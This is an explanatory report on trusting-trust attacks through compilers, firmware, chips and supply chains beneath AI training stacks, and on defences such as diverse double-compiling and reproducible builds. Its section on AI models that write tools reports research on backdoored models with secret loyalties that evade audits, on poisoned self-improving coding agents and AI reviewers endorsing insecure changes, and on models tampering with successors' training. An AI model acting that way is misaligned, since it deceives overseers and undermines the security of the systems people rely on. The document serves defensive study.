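# Trusting-trust attacks through compilers, firmware and hardware beneath AI training stacks

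## The layers beneath an AI training run and who makes them

A trusting-trust attack hides tampering in a tool so that the tool corrupts whatever it produces, even when the source code is clean. The name comes from a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run) that added a hidden entry point to the programs it translated. The idea also applies to anything else between source code and its effect, including the chip that runs the code.

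The training stack is everything a training run depends on, from chips and firmware through drivers, compilers and libraries to the training code, and no single country makes all of it. A company can manage this by buying from suppliers it has reason to trust. This is harder for a joint AI project, in which states pool machines to train a model together, because some members supply parts that others distrust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered having a verifier re-run part of a state's declared computing work in a data centre that all parties trust. They called such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The difficulty is that the verifier's own machines also depend on suppliers that some parties may distrust.

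### One training step, from the top down

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps. In each step the cluster takes a batch of examples and computes how wrong the model's predictions are. It then works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the effect that a small change in it would have on the error. In the simplest form of training, the update is

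w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose some layer of the stack adds an error δ to the gradient. The update becomes w_old − η · (g + δ). Random errors tend to average out over many steps. An error that somebody has chosen need not, and its effect stays in the weights after the cluster is switched off.

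The step begins in the training code, which fixes the order of the data, the shape of the model and the measure of error. Anyone who can edit this code can change anything about the run, but it is also the layer that every member can read. The framework beneath it, such as PyTorch or JAX, turns the training code into a list of mathematical operations and derives the gradient calculation automatically. A doctored framework could calculate a different gradient from the one the training code specifies.

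The machine learning compiler then translates those operations into compute kernels, small programs that run on a particular accelerator, for example to multiply two matrices. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or TPU, built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Libraries supply ready-made kernels for the most common operations. This layer is the closest to Thompson's original case. A tampered compiler or library could deliver a kernel that multiplies correctly on nearly all inputs and wrongly on a chosen few, even though nothing is wrong in the source code above it.

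The runtime sits next to the compiler and is the software that carries out the operations in order. *(A)iSpy* (2026) presents a malicious runtime module that monitors the arrays of numbers passing through the runtime and alters selected ones. The module added little overhead, and the paper describes its alterations as indistinguishable from the legitimate optimisations that runtimes routinely make.

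The driver runs on the server's ordinary processor. It loads compute kernels into the accelerator and manages the accelerator's memory, so it could swap one kernel for another during loading or overwrite weights directly. Firmware is software that is stored in a device and starts and controls its hardware. An accelerator's firmware sets up memory protections, checks what the driver loads and reports status to the software above. Malicious firmware can switch off a protection and still report that it is on.

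The next layer is the accelerator, which does the arithmetic. A circuit added to it could return a wrong product for one rare pattern of inputs, and the software above would contain no trace of the change. The weights and gradients are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. If a bit there is altered, every higher layer uses the new value as if it were the original.

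One accelerator is far too slow for a large run, so thousands of them each compute a gradient on their own share of the batch. Network cards carry these gradients between servers so that the cluster can combine them. A card that altered gradients in transit would change the combined gradient across the whole cluster. The last component, the baseboard management controller (BMC), is a separate small computer on the server board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Administrators also use it to install firmware, so a compromised BMC could replace the software of other devices without involving the server's operating system.

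In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced everything that 48 open-source projects depend on. The projects are in production use and cover data collection, training and serving. The total came to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. At a thousand lines a day, one reviewer would need about 1,700 working years. A training run uses only part of that code, and AI systems now read code much faster than people do, so the figure doesn't prove that a full review is impossible. But the total also leaves out closed libraries, firmware and chips.

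Their other point seems to matter more. Engineers can work out a script's behaviour from its text, but they cannot work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. They also cannot currently repeat a training run and get the same weights bit for bit. A digital fingerprint of the weights therefore shows that nobody has changed the file since the fingerprint was taken, but gives no evidence that the declared procedure produced it. Tampering in a low layer ends up in the weights, which are the hardest part to check.

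### Who makes each layer

The leading accelerator designers are mostly American. Nvidia supplies about 60% of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 70%. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that Nvidia's share fell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* lists Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei as the other large designers.

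More companies help design an accelerator than its brand suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, Google has designed seven generations of its TPU with the American firm Broadcom, and Taiwan's MediaTek also worked on the latest. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought, develops Amazon's Trainium with the American firm Marvell. Broadcom and Marvell together hold roughly 95% of this co-design business. Designers also depend on circuit-layout software and licensed, ready-made circuit blocks. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists Cadence and Synopsys (both American) and Arm (which it assigns to Britain and Japan) as dominant suppliers.

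The United States has 51% of chip design and 68% of design software and licensed circuits, but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging, according to the electronics news site Evertiq (2025). Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's share is closer to 90% for the most advanced chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on the same TSMC factories to make their competing accelerators, which weakens any check that compares one accelerator against another. Huawei is the main exception. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes its Ascend 910C on an older process, and Tom's Hardware reports that only around 20% of the chips are usable.

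Three companies make the memory. Two South Korean firms, SK hynix and Samsung, took more than four-fifths of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. SK hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because of rounding.

Packaging joins the memory and processor into one sealed part. The usual method is TSMC's CoWoS, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes its capacity as essentially under TSMC's control. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before shipment and package them about 8 weeks before. This timing is relevant to security because a chip spends months with other companies before its designer can test the finished product.

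Taiwanese companies also do most server assembly. Mexico Business News' *AI Drives Global Shift in Semiconductor Supply Chains* names Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Inventec and Mitac, all of which have opened American plants. Those plants still depend heavily on components from Taiwan, China, Malaysia and Vietnam, so an American assembly label is weak evidence about what is on the board.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Open or closed |
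|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch and JAX (both began at US companies) | Open source |
| Machine learning compilers and kernel libraries | Nvidia, Google, AMD, OpenAI (US) | Mixed: Google's XLA compiler, OpenAI's Triton and most of AMD's software are open; Nvidia's main matrix and neural network libraries and the TPU-specific part of Google's compiler are closed |
| Driver | The accelerator's designer | Mixed: AMD's is largely open; Nvidia publishes the part that runs inside the operating system and keeps the rest closed |
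| Accelerator firmware | The accelerator's designer | Closed |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom, Amazon with Marvell (US); Huawei (China) | Closed |
| Design software and licensed circuits | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Arm (UK, Japanese-owned) | Closed |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); far behind it, Samsung (South Korea) and SMIC (China) | Closed |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Closed, apart from published interface standards |
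| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Closed |
| Network cards and switches | Nvidia, Broadcom (US) | Chips and firmware closed; many drivers open |
| Server boards | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Inventec, Mitac (Taiwan) | Mostly closed; the Open Compute Project, an industry group, publishes some designs |
| Management controller | Aspeed (Taiwan) for the chip; AMI (US) for firmware | Chip closed; firmware either closed or based on the open-source OpenBMC |

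Source code is published only down to about the level of the driver. Even above that level, published source code doesn't establish what a machine is running, because a member still has to show that the program on the machine was built from that source.

### Three members and one cluster

Suppose three states share a cluster. The design member designs the accelerators and writes their firmware, drivers and compiler. The foundry member fabricates and packages the chips. The server member builds the chips into servers, installs the servers and maintains them for years. All three can read the training code and data, and they buy memory from outside suppliers. The real industry is less evenly divided, since Taiwanese firms lead in both fabrication and server assembly, but this split keeps the kinds of access separate.

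The design member sends out a layout and receives sealed parts. It wants to know whether the silicon matches the layout and, later, whether the servers still load the firmware it wrote. The foundry member holds the complete layout, which consists of billions of shapes with no explanation of their purpose. It wants to know whether the design, the closed firmware or the closed libraries contain functions that the documentation omits.

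The server member's staff handle the machines every day but can see very little of what is inside them. The member wants to know whether either of its partners has hidden something in the chips or their software. It also needs a way to show that it changed nothing, because after an unexplained fault, suspicion would fall first on whoever had physical access. Its partners need to clear themselves too, and the design member would have to do so without revealing a layout of enormous commercial value. The basic question for all three is whether the agreed code and data, run on uncompromised machines, would have produced the model they got.

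### What an attacker could be after

An attacker who controls part of the stack might want to steal the model's weights, stop the training run, or change what the model learns or does. Security specialists call these attacks on confidentiality, availability and integrity respectively. The best-known study of security for frontier models, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), covers only theft and explicitly excludes integrity and availability. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their systems running, and consider integrity the neglected one of the three. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, see a shift towards manipulating the outputs of AI systems, so attackers may be turning to integrity.

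Attackers can use similar access for different aims. From a single position in the runtime, the module in *(A)iSpy* recovered secret training settings, sabotaged the progress of training and strengthened hidden behaviour in the resulting model. A trusting-trust attack on a joint project could do any of these things. Changing the model is the aim that matters here, because stealing a copy leaves the members' own model intact and the members would notice a halted run.

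Among attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They think performance tests would catch sabotage fairly easily. Subversion is harder to catch when it is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (the payload) that appears only when a chosen condition (the trigger) is met. In one of their scenarios, a coding model writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software project. The same terms apply to a compiler or a chip, where the trigger might be a particular sequence of numbers and the payload a wrong result.

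Banerjee and Aarne also rank poisoned training data as the primary route to a compromised model. For an outside attacker, that is surely right. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and altering a chip costs vastly more than writing 250 documents. But a supplier inside a joint project already has the access that an outsider would have to buy or steal, and the other members can search the shared data for poison but cannot read the supplier's firmware. Poisoning is still cheaper for a member that contributes data, so the risk from the lower layers adds to the risk of poisoned data rather than replacing it.

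The stack may also contain accidental vulnerabilities, which are mistakes or physical weaknesses that somebody later exploits. One example is Rowhammer, in which repeated access to rows of memory cells makes bits flip in neighbouring rows. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed that one flipped bit in GPU memory could ruin a model's accuracy. A deliberate backdoor is hidden access that a supplier builds in on purpose. A compromised supplier may be honest and still ship a backdoor that an intruder put there. This happened early in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that attackers exploited a compromised component in the library's release process and published a version that stole users' passwords and keys.

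The remedy depends on which of these it was. A patch is enough for an accident, but a supplier that suffered an intrusion must also clean out its build systems, and a hostile supplier must be replaced. The flaw may look the same in every case, because a competent saboteur would make a backdoor resemble an ordinary programming error. If the design member found a hole in the server firmware, it would not know whether the server member had been careless, had been compromised by someone else, or had planted the hole deliberately.

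## The compiler trojan that leaves no trace in source code

In the 1970s the US Air Force ran Multics, a multi-user operating system, at its data centre in the Pentagon. Its contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code. Staff could then recompile the whole system to remove any tampering in the binaries, the compiled programs that a processor runs. Members of a joint AI project who distrusted a supplier would probably ask for source code too.

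Two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), explained in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* how a backdoor in the compiler could defeat this precaution. The altered compiler would detect when it was translating a protected part of Multics and add a second backdoor to the result. Honeywell's programmers had written the compiler in PL/I, the language it translated, so the alteration could also copy itself whenever anyone recompiled the compiler. The officers estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their earlier break-ins, which had taken about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

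Karger and Schell tested whether a manufacturer would pass on tampered software, though they never built the compiler backdoor. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how they planted a harmless change in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their original report hinted at the change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an odd error message turned up during an audit at General Motors.

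### Thompson's three stages

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built what the officers had described. He explained it in his Turing Award lecture, given in October 1983 and published the following August. In the published lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document". Karger and Schell later gave him a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

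He began with a program that prints its own source code. To avoid needing a full copy of itself inside itself, the program stores the text of its instructions once as data and uses it twice, first to print the data and then to print the instructions around it. It can also carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that too.

Next came a compiler that "learns" a fact missing from its source code. Programmers write certain invisible characters as short codes, such as \v for a vertical tab. If the compiler's source defines \v only as \v, the definition is circular, and a compiler that doesn't already support \v will reject it. So the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, compiles the compiler and installs the new binary. The programmer can then restore the circular definition, and it will compile. The number 11 is now only in the binary, which inserts it into each new version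 of the compiler it builds.

The last stage uses both ideas to hide a backdoor:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add a secret password to source
    if source is the compiler:
        add both of these rules to source
    translate source into a binary
```

The second rule needs the self-printing program because the compiler has to reproduce the code added to it. Thompson compiled this altered version with an unmodified compiler, installed the binary and deleted both rules from the source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to recompile the clean source got a binary that contained both rules. The login program also still accepted the secret password, which appeared in no source file.

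Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The compiler was only his example, and any program that handles other programs would have worked. He thought a well-placed bug in a processor's microcode, the lowest level of instructions inside the chip, would be almost impossible to detect.

### Running the original code

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked for it that September. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, so Thompson wrote it soon after the Air Force report. It is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script.

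Cox ran it in an emulator of a 1970s Unix system. The unmodified compiler was 10,724 bytes and the doctored one was 12,918. When he used the doctored compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. After he also rebuilt the login program, he could log in as the administrator with the secret password. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, and it too survived a rebuild from clean source.

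The code also has weaknesses. It makes the compiler a fifth larger, which anyone comparing it with a clean copy would notice. It finds its targets by searching for exact lines of text, so a programmer who rewrote a line it searches for in the login program would unknowingly disable the backdoor. A trojan aimed at software that changes every week would need a more reliable way to recognise its target.

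Thompson tried the attack on colleagues by arranging for another Bell Labs group, known as PWB, to copy the doctored compiler. The group's login program eventually acquired the backdoor. The group became suspicious because the compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Thompson told Cox that a bug added a stray zero byte to a stored piece of text on every pass. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes on the affair, the group rebuilt the compiler from assembly code (a readable form of processor instructions), which accidentally stopped the doctored code from copying itself. Thompson says they never worked out what had been wrong. They noticed only because of the bug, which isn't in the version that Cox ran.

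### Three properties, and four attacks to test them on

Thompson's compiler has three properties that define a full trusting-trust attack. The first is concealment, meaning that the tampering is absent from what an inspector reads. The second is persistence, meaning that the tampering survives when the inspector rebuilds everything, including the compiler, from clean source. The third is reach, the ability to corrupt the inspector's own tools. A program for examining binaries is itself a compiled binary, so a doctored compiler could make it skip the tampered code. Thompson's code didn't go that far, but it did stay inactive when a user asked the compiler to display its intermediate text.

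Induc, a virus discovered in August 2009, is the well-known attack closest to his design. It targeted the Delphi programming environment. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* describes how the virus added its code to the source of a standard library file, compiled that file and deleted the altered source. Every program the developer then compiled carried the virus. When one of those programs ran on another computer with Delphi, it infected that copy of Delphi too, as F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) also documents. Induc did nothing except spread, which helps explain why it went unnoticed for about a year. It got into security companies' databases of files known to be clean.

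XcodeGhost (2015) had wider effects but a simpler design. Apple's programming tool, Xcode, was slow to download in China, and someone posted altered copies on a file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that these copies contained an extra file, which they built into every iPhone app they compiled. The apps then collected details about the phone and sent them to the attackers. At least two passed Apple's review. Palo Alto Networks' follow-up, *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps*, counted more than 39 infected apps, including versions of WeChat. A developer who checked the altered Xcode's digital signature would have seen the extra files.

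Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported a backdoor in xz, a compression library found on many Linux systems. Most of it was in two files that looked like test data, and the script that assembled it appeared only in the official release packages, not in the project's public source repository. The backdoor did not involve a compiler. It interfered with remote logins and stayed inactive under some debugging tools. Freund investigated after noticing that logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

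The 2022 attack on PyTorch is the only one of these aimed at AI software. PyTorch's experimental builds depended on torchtriton, a package of the Triton compiler. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index, and the installation program downloaded it from there instead of getting the real one from PyTorch's own index. According to PyTorch (2022), the fake package stole files and login keys from machines that installed the experimental builds over five days in December. The stable releases were unaffected.

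| Attack | Concealment | Persistence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Yes | Yes | Possible, but barely used |
| Induc | Yes | Partly: running an infected program could bring it back | By accident, through the lists of clean files |
| XcodeGhost | Yes in the apps' source, but not in Xcode | No: a clean copy of Xcode ended it | No |
| xz | Partly: in test files and release packages | No: a build from untampered source lacked it | No: it avoided some tools but did not alter them |
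| torchtriton | Partly: PyTorch's own source was clean | No: uninstalling it was enough | No |

None of the four has all three properties. Cox thinks attackers don't need Thompson's method because there are far easier ways to attack a supply chain, and these cases support him. But they are weak evidence that nobody has used it, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed, and a successful trusting-trust attack is the kind least likely to be noticed. If the members of a joint project read one another's source code and build from it themselves, they also close off the easier routes, and a supplier that still wanted to interfere would have more reason to work below the source.

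### Which layers of the AI stack can reproduce a trojan

A trojan can reproduce only if the compromised tool helps build its own next version. Thompson's attack applies almost unchanged to ordinary C and C++ compilers. Developers normally use one version of these compilers to build the next, and they also use them to build much of the software higher in the stack, including large parts of the frameworks, drivers and machine learning compilers.

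A machine learning compiler, by contrast, doesn't translate its own source code, so if a member rebuilds it from clean source with an untampered C++ compiler, any tampering disappears. The same is true of frameworks and drivers, as long as the member has the source. These layers can hide a trojan well, but something else has to reinsert it after a clean rebuild. Members can't rebuild closed software, such as a closed kernel library, so they have to take each new version from the supplier, who can easily insert the trojan again.

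Tampered firmware can persist without any compiling because it stays in place when administrators reinstall everything above it. If it also controls its own updates, it could carry the tampering into the new version or report an update that never happened. Karger and Schell described a similar attack in 1974, a change to Multics' startup code that would insert other backdoors each time the machine started. They thought it would be hard to detect because few people understood the startup procedure.

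A hardware trojan doesn't need to reproduce, since rebuilding software doesn't change the chip. It seems far-fetched that a compromised chip in an engineer's computer could alter the design files of its successor. That would take years, and the trojan would have to recognise a layout that didn't exist when the trojan was designed.

Developers can also break the loop in software. Each version of the Go compiler is compiled with an earlier release, in a chain that starts with version 1.4, which is written in C. Anyone can rerun the chain and compare the result with the official binaries. The C compiler used at the start would still need checking, and they could test it against an unrelated compiler.

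### AI models that write the tools

The newest possible loop runs through AI models, because a model now writes and checks code at a company that builds its successors. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. People still choose the goals, and Anthropic says that its models do not yet design their successors alone.

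Concealment is easier in a model than in a compiler. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) points out that a careful analyst could find the extra instructions in Thompson's binary, whereas a model's weights contain no such instructions. If a compromised model wrote insecure code, its users might take it for an ordinary mistake. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to push users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises the experiment, auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs failed to tell them from normal models at realistic levels of access, and asking the models directly never exposed them.

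Persistence is harder to show. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested three self-improving coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. These agents keep the model's weights fixed but rewrite their own instructions or tools after scoring themselves on practice tasks. The researchers supplied poisoned tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off the check that confirms a website's identity, then gave the agents ordinary tasks on which the check should have stayed on. In the successful attacks, all 30 solutions from each agent left the check off, while none of the solutions from agents that had practised on clean tasks did.

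The researchers next let the contaminated agents keep improving on clean practice tasks, and at least 28 of 30 solutions were still insecure. A general security test hardly helped. Only practice tasks designed with knowledge of the original poison made a large difference, but even then only one of the three agents deleted the bad instruction completely. Three AI reviewers checked one agent's changes to itself, and in some runs all three endorsed making the insecure behaviour "universal and unconditional".

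This persistence is weaker than that of Thompson's compiler, which put its rules back after he had deleted them. The agents only kept an instruction that nothing in the clean tasks penalised, and the instruction was in plain text that a person could have read. The attack was also less reliable. With one agent, it succeeded only after the researchers had changed the agent's internal prompt, and attempts to plant a custom backdoor mostly failed.

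To fully match the compiler trojan, a compromised model would have to hide its behaviour in its weights and then recreate it in a successor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* outlines such a scenario from Davidson (2026), in which secretly loyal models tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. None of these experiments shows this happening. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, however, cites separate results that would help an attacker. Traits can pass from one model to another through training data even after filtering, and 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a model that screens for harmful content.

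An AI code reviewer most resembles a trojaned compiler in how much code it could affect if compromised. AI may be the only practical way to read all the code in a training stack, but a compromised reviewer could overlook the malicious lines. The agenda advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems those tools evaluate. In a joint project, this advice would rule out a reviewer the members had trained on the shared cluster, and probably one from the design member.

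## Checking one compiler with another

Thompson's attack seems to support a general argument that no check of a computer can be free of trust:

1. People cannot read a binary directly. They need a tool, such as a program that displays or compares files.
2. The tool is also a binary, and somebody built it with another tool.
3. A compromised tool can misreport what it examines or corrupt what it builds.
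4. So every check relies on a tool that the check itself did not cover, and checking that tool takes yet another one.

The chain of checks must go on forever, return to a tool it has already used, or stop at a tool that somebody trusts for other reasons. The best-known reply is Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). Wheeler accepts that the chain must end somewhere, but this doesn't show that every stopping point is equally bad. To test a suspect compiler, a defender needs only a second compiler that doesn't carry the same trojan. The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this test.

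Checking one compiler with another makes the attacker's job much harder, because someone who has corrupted the first compiler must also have corrupted the second in a matching way, and the defender can choose the second after the attack. The advantage disappears if the defender drops the suspect compiler and builds everything with the other one, because all the trust then rests on a single compiler again.

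### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer outlined the test in a few sentences online in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling (DDC) and worked it out in detail. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the suspect binary that supposedly came from s, and T an unrelated compiler. Let c(s, X) stand for the binary that compiler X produces from s. In the common case where a compiler has compiled itself, the steps are:

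```
1. Check that A can rebuild itself:    c(s, A) = A
2. Compile s with T:                   B1 = c(s, T)
3. Compile s again, using the result:  B2 = c(s, B1)
4. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit
```

The test works even though two different compilers never produce the same binary, which is a common objection to it. B1 will almost certainly differ from A, because T chooses different instructions. But if A is clean, A and B1 are two translations of the same program, so they should do the same thing when they get the same input. Similarly, two compilers would turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different binaries that both print 4. A compiler's output is another binary, so A and B1 should write identical files when given s, and B2 should equal A.

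If A contains a trojan that copies itself whenever A compiles s, A still rebuilds itself exactly and passes step 1. T has no such trojan, so B1 and B2 are both clean. The comparison then fails because A has code that B2 lacks. If a suitable T had existed for Thompson's compiler, B2 should have matched the smaller, unmodified binary from Cox's experiment rather than the doctored one.

| Suspect compiler A | Second compiler T | Does A rebuild itself? | Does B2 equal A? |
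|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Yes | Yes |
| Trojaned | Clean | Yes | No |
| Clean | Carries a trojan that targets s | Yes | No |
| Trojaned | Carries the same trojan | Yes | Yes, so the test misses it |

If a different compiler built A, the tester first compiles that parent compiler's source with T, then uses the result to compile s. This also works for two compilers that build each other, since T breaks the loop.

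A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that source, and the parent's source if there is one. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. DDC would not typically detect this, because it does not check whether a function in the source ought to be there.

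### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler stated the method in formal logic and used an automatic theorem prover to find three proofs. The first shows that if B2 equals A, and T translated the source accurately, then A exactly corresponds to s. The second shows that B2 will equal A under normal, untampered conditions, so a mismatch means that at least one of the assumptions is false. The third covers the case where an earlier compiler built A's parent, and derives one of those assumptions from others that may be easier to confirm. An attacker can therefore pass the check only by making an assumption false.

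The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. It may use random numbers if the tester can fix the seed, but timestamps can make its output differ between runs. T doesn't have to be deterministic.

T must also be able to compile s, including any non-standard language features that s uses. T has to handle only this one program and can be slow, which makes the requirement easier to meet. If no suitable compiler exists, a defender can adapt an existing compiler or write a new one.

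The tester needs the right source and the build settings. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack in which an attacker puts a trojan into the source of one version and removes it from the next. If the bad version compiles its successor, the successor's binary can carry the trojan even though its source is clean. Reviewers who read only the earliest and latest versions would miss the trojan. The safest defence is to test every release before anyone uses it to compile anything.

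The last assumption is that the computers running the test are not compromised. A compromised operating system could run a doctored compiler but return a clean copy whenever someone read the file. The tester can get around this by shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another one. Using a different type of processor also helps, as does using an old compiler from its original disks, because a compiler that predates A is unlikely to contain a trojan that recognises A. None of this is certain, and Wheeler compares a pass to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one.

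### What happened in practice

Wheeler first tried the method in 2005 on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as T. The binaries didn't match, even though nobody had tampered with tcc. After much searching, he found two causes. A bug made tcc use longer instructions than necessary when it compiled itself. tcc also stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but filled only 10, so the other two contained whatever happened to be in memory. After he worked around both problems, the binaries matched exactly.

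He next tested a pair of small Lisp compilers, one of which its author had deliberately corrupted. Both could rebuild themselves from the same clean source. DDC passed the clean compiler and failed the corrupted one, and the differing lines showed code that looked for a login program. This was the only one of his trials with a real trojan, and he knew about it.

To test DDC on a large compiler, Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the file. Wheeler then built his own copy of GCC and used Intel's compiler as T. He chose GCC 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not compile the newer versions he tried. The first results differed because GCC's build process, contrary to its documentation, reused an old copy of one library instead of rebuilding it. After he corrected this,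 the results matched bit for bit. The trial showed that DDC works on an industrial compiler, but it gave no evidence about the copies of GCC that other people were using.

The real-world use Wheeler discusses involves GNU Mes, a small C compiler. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but cautioned that three of the tests used GCC and that the distributions shared many components.

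Shared components can also carry the attack. In the GCC trial, Wheeler excluded the assembler, the linker and the other tools around the compiler from the test. Zimmermann (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, built a complete trusting-trust attack around one such tool, strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs and never handles source code. Zimmermann tampered with one copy of strip among the ready-made binaries from which the NixOS distribution builds itself. The payload passed from each generation of strip to the next and survived after the build stopped using the original copy. The build produced a complete graphical installer without errors, and almost every program in it had a backdoor.

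DDC could miss this if the same tampered strip processed both A and B2, since strip could add the same code to each. A tester can fix this by widening s to cover every tool that processes a binary. Wheeler's method allows s to include even the operating system, but the tester then needs the source for everything included and has much more work to do.

### Building up from a tiny seed

Another way to end the chain of checks is to make the last tool so small that a person can read it. In this approach, called bootstrappable builds, software developers start with a very small binary, the seed, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and continue until they have built a modern compiler.

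Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that the distribution had reduced its seed to 357 bytes, with more than 22,000 packages built on top of it. The seed only reads pairs of digits and letters, such as 58, and writes the byte that each pair stands for. Guix counts this binary as source code because the text version corresponds to it byte for byte, so a person could check it by hand.

The seed builds a series of simple tools, ending with a basic C compiler. That compiler builds GNU Mes, whose interpreter is about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes builds a version of tcc, tcc builds an old version of GCC, and old versions of GCC build newer ones. Each step uses readable source and a tool from the previous step. This approach doesn't need an unrelated T, but people still have to read the source at every step.

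The chain still depends on existing software and hardware. When Guix made the announcement, a separate 25 MiB program, about 70,000 times the size of the seed, directed the first builds. Everything ran on an existing Linux kernel and processor. The chain worked only on x86 machines, though Guix expected to add ARM and RISC-V soon.

Modern compilers make such chains harder to build. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since 2013. Rust is worse because each version needs the one before it and a new one comes out every six weeks, as matklad (2023) explains in *Reasonable Bootstrap*. He suggests distributing each Rust compiler in a simple, portable instruction format, so that nobody has to repeat the whole history. But this would bring back a large binary that needs checking, which could be done with DDC. A small seed works well with DDC because it leaves fewer binaries to test.

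### Reproducible builds in 2026

Both methods are most useful when ordinary software has reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets the same binary, bit for bit. Independent groups can then compare their results with the file a supplier distributes. This comparison alone doesn't stop a trusting-trust attack, because if every group uses the same tampered compiler, they will all get the same tampered program and find no discrepancy.

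Linux distributions have made good progress. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian had begun to block packages from the version it is preparing for release if they are new and others cannot reproduce them, or if they are existing packages that stop being reproducible. Rebuilders had reproduced over 98% of packages, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Debian still allows exceptions, as Gevers (2026) explained in a follow-up message.

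Python is much further behind, and most AI frameworks reach their users as Python packages. The July 2026 report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases by Jens Dietrich and colleagues. Only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds from two automatic tools were identical to the published files. A program that ignores harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had started from equivalent source. This check is useful for spotting crude tampering, but the members would have to trust that the differences it ignores are harmless. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python also lacks an agreed way to do reproducible builds.

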